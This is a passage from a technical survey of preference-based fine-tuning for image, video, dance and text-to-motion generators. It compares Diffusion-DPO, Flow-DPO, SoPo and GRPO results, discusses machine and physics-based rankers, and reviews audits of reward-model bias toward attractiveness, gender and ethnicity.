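Suppose the reference model has an error of 0.50 on both pictures, while the generator now has an error of 0.47 on the preferred one and 0.52 on the rejected one. The bracket is −0.03 − 0.02 = −0.05. With $\beta = 20$, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47. Part of that fall comes from the generator getting worse at restoring the rejected picture, and the formula does not limit how much worse it can get.

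Another weakness is that training applies the ranking at every noise level, although the ranker judged only the finished pictures. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that this makes it hard for the generator to learn about details, because the two pictures usually differ most in layout. If someone chose a picture for its well-drawn face, training also favours its composition.

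Image researchers often train on the public Pick-a-Pic pairs, as *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) does with two versions of Stable Diffusion. The developers of the image generator Qwen-Image instead had people pick the best and worst of its own outputs. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), some prompts also came with a reference picture that could replace the preferred sample, so the generator could learn from a picture better than any it makes itself.

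Clear pairs are harder to find for videos of people. *Implicit Preference Alignment for Human Image Animation* (2026) animates a still picture of a person, a task in which hands are a particular problem. A clear pair needs one video that is good in every frame and another that fails, but often both videos have good and bad frames. The method therefore trains only on good videos. This makes the data easier to collect but leaves out direct examples of what to avoid.

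### Flow-DPO on video

Flow-matching models predict a velocity, or direction of travel, instead of the noise. Liu and colleagues, who built the reward model VideoReward, adapted the Diffusion-DPO loss to these models as Flow-DPO. With $t$ running from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished sample), the squared error in the noise equals $t^2$ times the squared error in the velocity. A strict derivation therefore replaces the noise errors in the loss with velocity errors and multiplies $\beta$ by $t^2$. This reduces $\beta$ to a quarter of its full strength at $t = 0.5$ and to nearly zero close to pure noise.

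In their experiments, this weighting harmed the results, so they kept $\beta$ constant. They explain that a weak $\beta$ at high noise levels lets the generator stray too far. They suggest that the same weighting may be why an earlier attempt at DPO with flow matching made an image generator worse. *Avatar Forcing* (2026) uses the same kind of loss for the movements of an animated head, with a separate noise level for each frame.

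Liu and colleagues tested several methods on their own billion-parameter text-to-video model. The table shows how often VideoReward scored the trained model's video higher than the original model's for the same prompt, and the total score on VBench, a separate automatic test.

| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to prompt | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83.19 |
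| Ordinary training on preferred videos | 61% | 76% | 46% | 82.31 |
| Ordinary training weighted by score | 59% | 70% | 48% | 82.27 |
| Flow-DPO with $\beta t^2$ | 88% | 91% | 28% | 80.90 |
| Flow-DPO with constant $\beta$ | 91% | 81% | 68% | 83.41 |

Only Flow-DPO with a constant $\beta$ improved all three qualities. The strictly derived version did best on motion, but in most cases its videos matched the prompt less well than the original model's. Ordinary training on the preferred videos helped less, so the rejected videos evidently contain useful information.

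These percentages overstate how much human rankings improved the model. Before training, the team replaced the labels on its pairs with labels from VideoReward, to simulate human feedback and compare the methods fairly. The percentages therefore show how well each method trained the model to match VideoReward's labels. On VBench, a more independent test, the best version gained only 0.22 points overall. Its score for matching the prompt rose from 78.46 to 80.26, while its quality score fell from 84.37 to 84.19. The team also had people compare the trained model with the original and reports that their judgments confirmed the improvement.

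Training for too long with Flow-DPO badly damaged the videos, even as certain scores kept improving. To prevent this, the team used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

### DPO and reinforcement learning on the same rankings

In 2024, Sheng and colleagues made the most direct comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning for movement. They used the human choices in InstructMotion for both methods. Their generator, MotionGPT, produces tokens, so they could use exact probabilities.

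The researchers used their overfitted reward model for reinforcement learning, although its loss had fallen to zero on the training pairs while rising on others. MotionGPT learned to produce tokens that were very unlikely under the reference model but received very high scores from the reward model, so the score and the KL divergence spiked together. Switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, reduced these spikes. But runs without spikes did no better on the automatic measures, and the researchers recommend DPO instead.

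The table shows results on the HumanML3D test set. Match to the prompt is how often a separate network, comparing each movement with several descriptions, ranks the right one first. Variety is the average distance between movements made from the same prompt.

| Source of the movements | Right description first | FID | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of people | 49.4% | 0.002 | – |
| MotionGPT | 40.5% | 0.178 | 3.50 |
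| Reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 0.217 | 3.20 |
| DPO, standard loss | 41.8% | 0.254 | 2.83 |
| DPO, IPO loss | 42.6% | 0.219 | 2.52 |
| DPO, IPO loss, without LoRA | 39.4% | 0.276 | 3.29 |

The result usually quoted for DPO uses the IPO loss (identity preference optimization). This variant drops the Bradley-Terry model and pulls the gap between the two log ratios towards a fixed target, so the loss doesn't reward widening the gap further. With the standard loss, DPO beat reinforcement learning at matching the prompt by only 0.3 percentage points, with error margins of about the same size, and its FID was worse. Without LoRA, even the IPO version fell below the original MotionGPT. DPO's success here therefore depended on strong regularization, which makes sense for a dataset with only about 2,000 choices.

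MotionGPT's movements were 28% less varied in the best version. FID also worsened, but Sheng and colleagues consider it an inaccurate measure of movement quality because people preferred the new output. Two graduate students compared movements from DPO and the original MotionGPT for 50 prompts not used in training. On average, they chose DPO's more often at every randomness setting tried. They did not judge the output of reinforcement learning, so the evidence for DPO's advantage over it comes only from automatic measures.

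Most of the improvement came from pairs that rankers labelled "much better" or "better". Adding the weaker preferences slightly improved the match to the prompt but lowered the quality of the movement. The standard loss gives a doubtful choice the same target as an obvious one, so weak preferences can easily add noise. The researchers advise rankers to focus on pairs that look considerably different.

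The number of pairs mattered less. The right description came first 42.2% of the time with a fifth of the data (roughly 400 choices) and 41.7% with three fifths. A small set of clear choices may therefore be enough for a first improvement, at least for a generator with as much room to improve as MotionGPT.

### Recorded movements and fresh mistakes

In *SoPo*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for a better source of pairs. A generator trained with DPO on a fixed set of pairs learns to avoid the rejected movements in that set. If it tends to fail at a cartwheel in ten ways and the set shows only one of them, it may keep making the other nine mistakes.

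The alternative is to generate new movements during training and have a reward model rank them. This reveals the generator's current mistakes, but when the generator already handles a prompt well, DPO still makes one movement in each pair less likely, even though both are good. Excellent movements that the generator rarely produces also rarely enter training. If one attempt in a thousand is excellent, a set of four contains one only 0.4% of the time.

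SoPo combines the two approaches by taking the preferred movement from a dataset of recordings and the rejected one from the generator's latest output. For each prompt, the generator makes two or four movements, and TMR, a network that measures how well a movement matches a text, picks the worst. If even the worst one scores at least 0.45, the program rejects nothing and trains on the recording alone. With $h(y)$ for the log ratio $\log\left(p_\theta(y)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right)$, the loss is

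$$L = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma\left(\beta_w h(w) - \beta h(l)\right) & \text{if the worst movement scores below 0.45} \\ -\log \sigma\left(\beta_w h(w)\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For diffusion models, denoising errors again replace the log ratios. The weight $\beta_w$ is $\beta(2 - S)$, where $S$ is the similarity between the recording and the generated movement least like it. A recording with $S = 0.9$ gets a weight of $1.1\beta$, and one with $S = 0.3$ gets $1.7\beta$, so training emphasizes recordings that differ clearly from the generator's output.

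Tan and colleagues compared the options on an improved version of the diffusion model MLD. Lower is better in both columns.

| Training | Distance between text and movement | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.052 | 0.450 |
| DPO on stored pairs | 3.080 | 0.470 |
| DPO on newly generated pairs | 3.010 | 0.410 |
| Simple combination of the two | 2.985 | 0.340 |
| SoPo | 2.939 | 0.174 |

Training on stored pairs alone made the model slightly worse, training on new pairs helped a little, and SoPo reduced FID by 61%. SoPo's gains were smaller on other models, with FID falling by 10% for a fast version of MDM and by 18.5% for the original MLD. An earlier method, MoDiPO, uses the generator to produce both movements in each pair before training. It lowered MLD's FID more than SoPo did but barely changed how well the movements matched their descriptions.

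The matching network ranked the right description first for 52.8% of the improved MLD's movements with SoPo, up from 50.4% without it, compared with 51.1% for real recordings. A generator that scores higher than recordings of people on this measure has probably learned to make movements that matching networks can easily match to descriptions, which need not look better to a viewer. TMR, which was used to choose the rejected movements, is also a matching network. The researchers did run a user study to check for over-optimization and report that SoPo avoids it.

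No one compared the movement pairs that SoPo used. The method assumes that a recording is better than the generator's worst attempt, which is usually reasonable but can fail with faulty recordings like those in HumanAct12. SoPo can also teach a generator only movements that someone has already recorded, so it lacks one of the main advantages of human rankings, which is that they need no motion capture.

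### DPO followed by reinforcement learning

In December 2025, Tencent's team used DPO on the human preference pairs for *HY-Motion 1.0*, then used Flow-GRPO to enforce stricter limits because it found DPO weak at this. One Flow-GRPO reward came from a TMR network trained by the team, and the other penalised physical errors such as sliding feet and a drifting pelvis. Because this stage came after the training on human preferences, it could have undone some of that training's effect.

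On a test set of more than 2,000 prompts, people rated the finished HY-Motion model 3.24 out of 5 for following the prompt, against 2.31 for the best of four earlier models. For motion quality, the ratings were 3.43 and 3.11. But HY-Motion also has a billion parameters and learned from over 3,000 hours of movement, so these ratings don't show how much the human rankings contributed.

The report's other tables compare versions of different sizes, from 0.05 billion to 1 billion parameters, and one version trained only on the best 400 hours of data. Increasing the size raised the rating for following prompts from 3.10 to 3.34, and adding the larger dataset raised it from 3.05 to 3.20. None of the tables compares the model before DPO, after DPO and after Flow-GRPO. Tencent's team writes that DPO drastically improved the model's "Pass Rate" but gives no figure for it.

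Such a comparison would need many ratings. In the size comparison, the billion-parameter version scored 3.34 for both following prompts and motion quality. In the comparison with rivals, the released model of that size scored 3.24 for following prompts and 3.43 for motion quality. If these are the same model, ratings can shift by about 0.1 between tests, which could hide a modest effect of the preference stage.

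### EchoAvatar's comparison

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this stage separately in EchoAvatar (May 2026), which generates dance from music and gestures from speech. They trained one copy of the model with DPO on human preference pairs and another with GRPO on two automatic rewards, one for the estimated quality of the movement and one for how well it matched the audio.

Participants then compared each trained copy with the original model. They watched two ten-second clips made for the same audio and rated their preference from −2 to 2, where a positive number meant they preferred the trained copy. The table shows the average overall preference with its 95% interval, the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well.

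| Training | Dance | Gesture | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9.465 |
| DPO on human pairs | 0.085 (−0.085 to 0.255) | 0.169 (−0.100 to 0.438) | 12.39 |
| GRPO on automatic rewards | 0.188 (−0.023 to 0.399) | 0.059 (−0.132 to 0.250) | 24.13 |

On average, GRPO improved dance more and DPO improved gesture more. Chen and colleagues conclude that people judged the model better after training with either method, and that each method suits a different kind of movement. They explain that dance tolerates or even benefits from exaggeration, while conversational gestures need subtlety, which DPO's more cautious training preserves.

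The explanation is plausible, but the data do not establish it. All four intervals include zero, so each result is consistent with a gain, no change or a slight loss. The same is true of the separate ratings for human likeness and for matching the beat. Participants also never compared DPO with GRPO directly. If the comparisons are independent, GRPO leads on dance by 0.10 ± 0.27 and DPO leads on gesture by 0.11 ± 0.33, so even the direction of each difference could be due to chance.

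The four averages are weak evidence that this stage of training has a small benefit in general. All four are positive, and pooling them as independent results gives about 0.11, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.21. The true interval is probably wider, because one person's judgments of several clips are not fully independent. A large benefit is unlikely, since even the highest of the four upper limits is 0.44 on a scale that goes up to 2. The same study clearly detected a bigger effect, a preference of 0.555 ± 0.198 for the gestures of a model trained on both dance and speech over those of one trained on speech alone.

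The changes in FID are larger but harder to interpret. FID rose by about 31% with DPO and more than doubled with GRPO, leaving GRPO's movements further from the recordings than those of EDGE, an older dance generator (18.06). Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to a narrower range of movements, concentrated on those with high rewards. Their measure of diversity fell from 20.70 to 19.67 with DPO but rose slightly to 20.89 with GRPO, so it does not clearly support this explanation for GRPO. The measure depends on how far the joints move from their average positions, so exaggerated movements could have masked a loss of variety. Alternatively, GRPO may have shifted the style of the movements without narrowing their range.

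DPO and GRPO differed in both the algorithm and the source of the feedback, so one cannot tell which caused the difference in FID. The team also tried PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning, with the same quality and audio rewards as GRPO. Its FID was 24.97, so the result does not seem specific to GRPO. To separate the two causes, one could fit a reward model to the human pairs and use it for GRPO, or use the automatic rewards to choose pairs for DPO.

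## Rankings made by machines instead of people

Movement researchers have few human rankings to work with. InstructMotion contains 2,216 usable choices. MotionPercept is much larger, but its rankers never saw a prompt, so their answers cannot teach a generator to follow one. Gao, Song and colleagues (2025) call large-scale human labelling "economically unfeasible" in *MotionFlux*. Many teams therefore use programs to rank or score samples, as with the automatic rewards in *HY-Motion 1.0* and EchoAvatar. Every such program relies on an assumption about what people would prefer, and few teams have checked that assumption against human choices.

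### Damaging dances on purpose

Developers can rank dances without human judges by deliberately making some of them worse. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Explore 3D Dance Generation via Reward Model from Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, which introduced a system called E3D2. They started with Bailando, a token-by-token generator that picks each pose of a dance from a codebook. At every step, the program had a 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of replacing Bailando's choice with a random one. The researchers assumed that more random poses make a worse dance, so they ranked the dances by noise level. They trained a reward model on pairs of excerpts from different levels, using the Bradley-Terry loss, and then used reinforcement learning to train Bailando to earn higher scores from it.

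The reward model picked the less damaged excerpt about 97% of the time, but noise levels determined the correct answers, so this figure doesn't measure agreement with people. The average score fell from 206 at the lowest noise level to 128, 52, −20 and −92 as noise increased. Each drop was 71 to 79 points, so the score works almost like a count of random poses. It can steer a generator away from incoherent movement, but dances without random poses can still differ in originality or expression, and the training pairs contained no judgments about either.

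After training, one version of FID fell from 28.6 to 26.3, and a measure of variety rose from 6.27 to 7.96, close to the 8.19 of real dancers. The generator also performed a Thomas flair, a difficult street-dance move that was in the recordings but that Bailando had not produced. Alignment with the beat hardly changed (0.2220 to 0.2232), probably because the four noisier levels differed little on this measure, so the ranking contained little information about timing. Wang and colleagues say their dances fit human preferences better, but they support this with automatic measures and example dances.

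Another experiment rewarded beat alignment directly, which raised it from 0.222 to 0.244. But a second version of FID, where lower is better, rose from 9.95 to 24.58, and the variety of poses in the dances fell from 6.22 to 3.56.

### Matching movement to text

For text-to-motion models, the usual substitute for human judges is a matching network such as TMR, which compares text with movement much as CLIP compares text with images. *MoDiPO* (Pappa, Collorone et al., 2024) generated several movements per prompt with the diffusion models MLD and MDM and ranked them by the scores of such networks. It then drew the preferred sample at random from the top half of the ranking and the rejected one from the bottom half, and trained with DPO. This worked slightly better than always pairing the best with the worst.

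Training lowered MLD's FID by 39%, from 0.459 to 0.281. Oddly, the match to the prompt did not improve. The right description was among the top three 75.3% of the time, compared with 75.5% before. Perhaps badly broken movements also match their prompts poorly, so ranking by text match mainly removes those.

MotionFlux is a fast flow-matching model. Gao and colleagues scored its samples with TMR++, a newer version of TMR, and trained the model on the best and worst for each prompt. The gains were small. FID fell from 0.086 to 0.078, and the share of cases where the right description ranked first rose from 53.0% to 53.6%. In a separate test, generating ten samples and keeping the one with the highest TMR++ score lowered FID from 0.102 to 0.086, twice the reduction from training.

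Neither team had people judge the results. *AToM* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes a test that suggests how often such rankings are right. It used the text and movement encoders published with the HumanML3D dataset, the same pair that Pappa and colleagues had used for ranking. On the 2,216 human choices in InstructMotion, the encoders ranked the clip the person chose higher 66.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Sheng's human rankers had agreed with each other 84% of the time, although on a very small sample. By this measure, about a third of the encoders' labels would contradict a person's choice, though probably fewer for pairs that are far apart in the ranking.

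### GPT-4V as the judge

Han and colleagues replaced human rankers with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes pictures as well as text. They had GPT-4 combine actions from HumanML3D into 5,276 prompts, and MotionGPT generated six to ten movements for each. A program rendered every movement as a video and sent every eighth frame to GPT-4V, together with the prompt and a scoring rule. They paired movements whose scores differed enough, producing 80,000 preference pairs. The table shows the rules and the results of training MotionGPT on these pairs with DPO's IPO loss.

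| Type of prompt | GPT-4V's scoring rule | FID before and after | People who preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to five actions | 5 if all appear, otherwise 0 | 0.340 → 0.400 | 84.4% |
| Three actions in order | 5 if correct, 4 if in the wrong order, 3 to 1 if actions are missing | 0.655 → 0.613 | 74.4% |
| One action repeated | 3 if the count is right, 2 if it is wrong, 1 for the wrong action | 1.409 → 1.165 | 70.0% |

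Fifty people each compared five pairs of movements for every type of prompt and could call a tie. Their preference is clear, but they answered much the same question as GPT-4V. For repeated actions, the instructions told them to look for the right action and the right number of repetitions, so if the prompt asked for three jumps, a figure that jumped three times with its feet sliding along the ground could beat one that jumped twice perfectly.

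The automatic measures did not reflect most of this improvement. People preferred the trained model most strongly for prompts with several actions, yet its FID got slightly worse on those prompts. The encoders ranked the right description first 16.0% of the time both before and after training. A missing action apparently has little effect on these encoders' rankings, even when it is obvious to a viewer. This is a good reason to distrust the rankings for long prompts, in both training and testing.

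GPT-4V agreed with InstructMotion's rankers on 69.8% of the pairs, 3.7 percentage points more than the encoders. In this test it compared two clips directly, whereas for AToM it scored each clip separately, so the accuracy of AToM's labels may differ. GPT-4V was also given only every eighth frame, which at HumanML3D's 20 frames per second is one picture every 0.4 seconds, and jitter or a short slide of the foot can easily fall between two pictures. Newer models may be better judges, but a developer would have to check them against human rankings in the same way.

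### Physics

A dance generator usually outputs the positions of bones. An arm that passes through the chest looks fine on a stick figure, and the fault appears only once a program adds the surface of the body. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skeleton2Stage*, used a physics simulator to find such faults. They trained a controller to copy recorded movements with a simulated body that is subject to gravity and friction and whose parts collide with each other. When the controller receives a generated dance, it copies it as closely as the simulated physics allows. The reward measures how close the copy comes:

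$$r = \sum_j w_j\, e^{-\alpha_j \lVert x_j - \hat{x}_j \rVert}$$

Here $x_j$ is one aspect of the generated dance, such as the joint rotations, and $\hat{x}_j$ is the same aspect of the copy. One of the terms has $w = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 60$. This term is 0.33 for an error of 0.01 and 0.03 for an error of 0.05. A second reward penalises feet that float above the ground or sink into it.

Jia and colleagues added a reward for speed and acceleration because a dance is easiest to copy when the dancer barely moves. Without this reward, training reduced the average amount of movement by 29%. The table compares recordings of real dancers with dances generated by EDGE before and after the full training. Lower is better in the first three rows.

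| Measure | EDGE | After training | Recorded dancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts passing through each other | 176.4 | 90.4 | 135.3 |
| Implausible foot contact | 0.87 | 0.34 | 1.47 |
| Gap between feet and ground | 11.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Amount of movement | 0.474 | 0.467 | 0.488 |

The trained generator did better than real dancers on all three measures of physical faults. Real bodies cannot pass through themselves, so the dancers' figure of 135.3 presumably comes from errors in the recordings or from using a standard body shape for everyone. Clasped hands and folded arms are especially likely to trigger such errors, which a generator can avoid by producing movements that keep the limbs apart. Training moved the arms outwards in several of the published examples.

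Forty people compared the dances. They preferred the trained version to the original EDGE 70% of the time and found it more physically plausible 77.5% of the time. If each person answered once, the true preference rate could be between about 55% and 82%. They found the generated dance more plausible than the recordings only 42.5% of the time, even though the generated dance had fewer measured faults. FID got slightly worse with training, but the MotionCritic score rose from −4.10 to 2.26. That score is useful evidence because MotionCritic learned from human rankings and was not used in the training.

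For robots, physical faults matter even if nobody can see them. In *PhysMoDPO*, Zhang, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) generated 12 movements per prompt with the text-to-motion model MotionStreamer and had a simulated controller perform each one. They scored each performance on how closely the controller followed the movement, how much the feet slid, and how well the performance matched the prompt according to TMR. One movement counted as preferred over another only if it scored better on all three. This rule avoids arbitrary weights but discards many pairs. If the three scores were independent, only a quarter of pairs would have a winner, or about 16 of the 66 pairs per prompt.

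Used alone, the reward for being easy to follow favoured "overly conservative motions". With all the rewards, the movements became smoother, and the right description was among the top three 85.2% of the time, up from 83.1%. Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to OmniControl, which generates movement from a prompt and target paths for some joints, and reduced its error in following these paths by 35%. However, after they retrained OmniControl in the ordinary way on varying numbers of target joints, their method reduced the error by less than 2%, so most of the 35% gain made up for a weakness in the original training.

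Twenty people watched 40 pairs of videos of a real humanoid robot and chose PhysMoDPO's movements more often than OmniControl's for following the text, smoothness and stability. Neither the PhysMoDPO team nor Jia's measured how often its rewards agree with people on individual pairs. The nearest evidence comes from the MotionPercept tests, in which simple rules about contact with the ground agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time.

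### Combining rewards

In MotionRFT (2026), Tan and colleagues add a fourth reward, for similarity to a recording of the same prompt, to MotionReward's scores for text match, human preference and authenticity. The preference score matched people's choices on 86.1% of MotionPercept's test pairs, compared with 85.1% for their version of MotionCritic. The encoders and GPT-4V scored far lower, at 66% and 70%, but on a different dataset with a harder question. A model trained on human choices can be expected to predict them better.

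The authenticity part is a classifier that separates recordings from generated movement. Its reported accuracy is 91.8%, but the published precision and recall imply that about 85% of the test clips belonged to one class and that the classifier mislabelled about half of the rest. Neither part has much influence on training, because the match to the prompt and the similarity to a recording each carry 500 times the weight. MotionRFT therefore mostly trains a generator to score well on a matching network.

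### Grading with the same kind of model

Applied to an improved version of MLD, MotionRFT raised the share of movements whose correct description ranked first, from 54.8% to 60.3%. Recorded movements score 51.1%, so the generator has probably learned, as with SoPo, to make movements that suit matching networks but don't necessarily look better to a viewer. Movements made from the same prompt also became 20% less varied.

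One network trained the generator and another tested it, but both learned from HumanML3D and may share the same weaknesses. MoDiPO went further and ranked its training pairs with the same HumanML3D encoders that the standard tests use. This overlap does not explain most of its improvement, since MLD's FID also fell to 0.303 when TMR ranked the pairs, and MDM did better with the TMR ranking. It is still unknown whether either version looks better to people.

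Physics-based methods can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues used one controller both to rank the training pairs and to perform the movements in the main tests, and they acknowledge that a fixed controller can bias the pairs. They therefore also tested the movements on a simulated robot with a different body and its own controller. The gains there were smaller. The right description was among the top three 76.4% of the time, compared with 75.6%, and jerk fell by 5%. The videos of the real robot are a stronger check because they involved a third controller and human judges.

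### What machines do better

Developers can renew automatic rankings as the generator changes, which is the most practical advantage of these rankings. Gao and colleagues tested this by training MotionFlux for four rounds. When they reused the same pairs in every round, the TMR++ score began to fall by the second round and FID rose sharply. Both measures kept improving when each round used new pairs from the latest generator. Renewing human rankings this way would require new annotation every round.

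Han and colleagues got their best results with around 2,000 pairs and worse results with more, which they attribute to noise in the labels. With about 3,500 pairs, roughly the size of InstructMotion, GPT-4V's labels gave a better FID than human labels (0.177 against 0.260) and an almost identical match to the prompt. The two sets used different prompts, and nobody had people compare the resulting generators. Even so, the result suggests that a few thousand machine labels can be about as useful as a few thousand human ones for teaching a model to follow prompts.

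A matching network also gives the same movement the same score every time, while human rankers get tired. This consistency doesn't help when the score is wrong. Many of the rankers' careless mistakes cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a network that fails to detect missing actions does so in every pair, so training keeps pushing the generator the same way.

The case for replacing human rankers with machines is strongest for physical correctness. People see a clip from one camera angle and cannot tell whether the figure's muscles and balance would allow the movement, whereas a simulator tests this directly. The result still depends on what the simulator contains. Zhang and colleagues had to remove prompts such as "go upstairs" because their simulated world had no stairs, so a figure making climbing motions would have fallen.

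## Biases about people's looks, gender and ethnicity

People who rank pictures of a person may respond to that person's looks as well as to the quality of the picture. A reward model trained on their rankings can learn the same response, and a generator trained to raise the model's score can then change who appears in its output. Three audits have measured parts of this process. Mannering and colleagues studied attractiveness, from the rankers to the generated faces. Abdel Magid and colleagues examined how reward models respond to gender and ethnicity. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, followed gender and ethnicity from two ranking datasets into generated videos of people moving. Text-to-motion models produce skeletons with no face or skin colour, so these biases matter mainly in images and video.

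### How looks affect a ranking

Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online and used the answers of 47. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. The researchers told them all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Participants then rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity. At the end, the researchers revealed the deception and let people withdraw their answers.

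The main test used only the two photographs in each set. Both were real, so neither should have ranked higher for looking less artificial. Participants still tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. If attractiveness made no difference, a result this strong would occur in fewer than two of every 1,000 such studies.

Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Both groups favored attractive faces, but the group ranking by aesthetic preference favored them more (p = 0.028). This was a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so a larger study is needed to confirm that the wording has an effect. People who took longer showed less bias, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

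Participants did not rank familiar faces significantly higher, which reduces the concern that using celebrity photographs distorted the result. A more serious weakness is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have given higher ratings to the ones they had just put first. Ratings from a separate group would avoid this. A flattering portrait may also have better lighting, which makes both the face and the photograph look better.

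Cai and colleagues looked for bias in existing rankings. They used AI models to label the gender, ethnicity and activity of the people shown in 28,783 image pairs from HPD v2 and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic. When one image showed a man and the other a woman, HPD v2 rankers chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities, while Pick-a-Pic users chose the woman more often for 11 of 18. If a coin toss decided each activity, splits at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time for HPD v2 and 48% of the time for Pick-a-Pic. These counts are therefore weak evidence of bias, particularly for Pick-a-Pic.

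They also report a strong preference for White people, at 43% in HPD v2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. These percentages do not establish a preference, because there is no matching figure for how often White people appeared in the images rankers chose from. If a generator draws mostly White people, most of the chosen images will show White people even if the rankers ignore ethnicity.

### Effects on leaderboards

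Leaderboards such as LMArena turn people's choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one generator's rating is $d$ points above another's, its expected share of wins is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Mannering and colleagues used Elo ratings, which are the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, to test whether looks could change a leaderboard. From each set of four faces, they took the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face. The photographs had an average attractiveness rating of 34.1, and the generated faces 67.9. They treated the participants' rankings as matches between a team of photographs and a team of generated faces. Both teams started at 1,500 points, and the researchers replayed the matches 10,000 times in random order.

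The generated faces finished with an average rating of 1,562, compared with 1,438 for the photographs. With that 124-point gap, a generated face should win against a photograph about 67% of the time. The gap was 117 points among people who ranked by fidelity and 131 among those who ranked by aesthetic preference.

The researchers then reversed the selection, so that the photographs were the more attractive team. The photographs won by only 12 Elo points, but the teams' attractiveness ratings were also much closer, differing by 9.8 points instead of 33.8. A straight line through the two results would put the generated faces about 19 Elo points ahead if both teams were equally attractive, so participants apparently saw little difference in quality between the photographs and the generated faces. The simulation therefore shows that looks can decide between images of similar quality, but not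 that they outweigh obvious faults. Using the same people's ratings to choose the teams may also have exaggerated the gap.

Many comparisons on a real leaderboard contain no faces. Suppose a fifth of them do, and two generators are equal except that one draws more attractive people and wins 67% of those comparisons. It would win 53% overall, a lead of about 24 points, which could change the order of two closely matched generators. Mannering and colleagues present their result as a possible weakness of leaderboards, but they did not measure the distortion on any existing leaderboard.

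### Which faces score higher

To test reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 celebrity photographs with a network that changes one attribute at a time, such as age or hair colour. They varied 40 attributes by random amounts, which gave 16,000 pictures. They then used the reward models to score every picture against the caption "a photo of a face" and measured the correlation between the scores and the strength of the edits. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfect linear relationship, and 0 that they have no linear relationship.

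| Scoring model | Trained on human preferences between images | Correlation with "attractive" | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | Yes | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | Yes | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | Yes | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| CLIP | No | Outside the top five | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |
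| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | No | Outside the top five | Blond hair (0.37) |

PickScore and HPSv2.1 both started as versions of CLIP, so the strong link between their scores and attractiveness probably comes from training on rankings. HPSv2.1 also gave lower scores to faces edited to look chubby (−0.58), and PickScore gave higher scores to younger ones (0.56).

ImageReward has the weakest link of the five preference models, and the link disappeared when a language model wrote a separate caption for each picture. For the other four, detailed captions usually weakened the link but did not remove it. Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward benefited from its rankers' instructions, which stressed fidelity and match to the prompt. Their experiment with wording fits this explanation, but ImageReward also differs from the others in its images, rankers and starting network.

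Editing a face can damage the picture, and an edit towards "unattractive" may leave more visible faults. The researchers therefore also tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs, since its training data had included real photographs. The correlation between score and attractiveness was 0.35 in both CelebA-HQ and a second collection with beauty ratings from 1 to 5. Attractiveness thus accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores, a clear but moderate influence.

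They also give one example in which looks outweigh visible faults. Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) generated an attractive face with misshapen irises and odd teeth, while GPT-Image-2 (2026) generated a cleaner but unattractive version of the same face. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the older generator's picture higher. A single pair chosen as an illustration cannot show how often this happens.

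### Gender and ethnicity in the scores

Abdel Magid and colleagues used three public collections of matched pictures, called counterfactual sets: CausalFace, SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS. Each set shows nearly the same face or scene several times, with a person of a different gender or ethnicity in each picture. The researchers scored every picture with prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" or "a photo of an honest person" and fitted the formula

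$$s \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\rho + \beta_2\gamma + \beta_3(\rho \times \gamma)$$

Here $\rho$ is the ethnicity of the person shown and $\gamma$ is their gender. The coefficient $\beta_2$ gives the difference in score between women and men, in standard deviations, and $\beta_3$ captures effects that appear only for particular combinations of ethnicity and gender. If a model scored only picture quality, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ should be close to zero.

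Prompts about occupations produced the largest gender differences, making up an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the widest gaps for each reward model. Pictures of men scored higher for occupations in which most American workers are men, and also for a substantial number in which most are women. Pictures of women scored higher for many of the mostly female occupations, but not for the mostly male ones. The differences were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, whose pictures include uniforms and workplaces, which make the score depend less on the person's gender.

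For ethnicity, HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest on average. This held even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest", so the high rank does not just reflect a link between White people and good qualities. PickScore showed a smaller tendency in the same direction. VQAScore, which measures how likely a vision-language model is to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture matches a text, ranked pictures of White people highest for flattering prompts but much lower for unflattering ones. This pattern did not come from human rankings, because VQAScore is not based on them.

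Counterfactual pictures are never perfectly matched. Some also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, and those details can affect the score.

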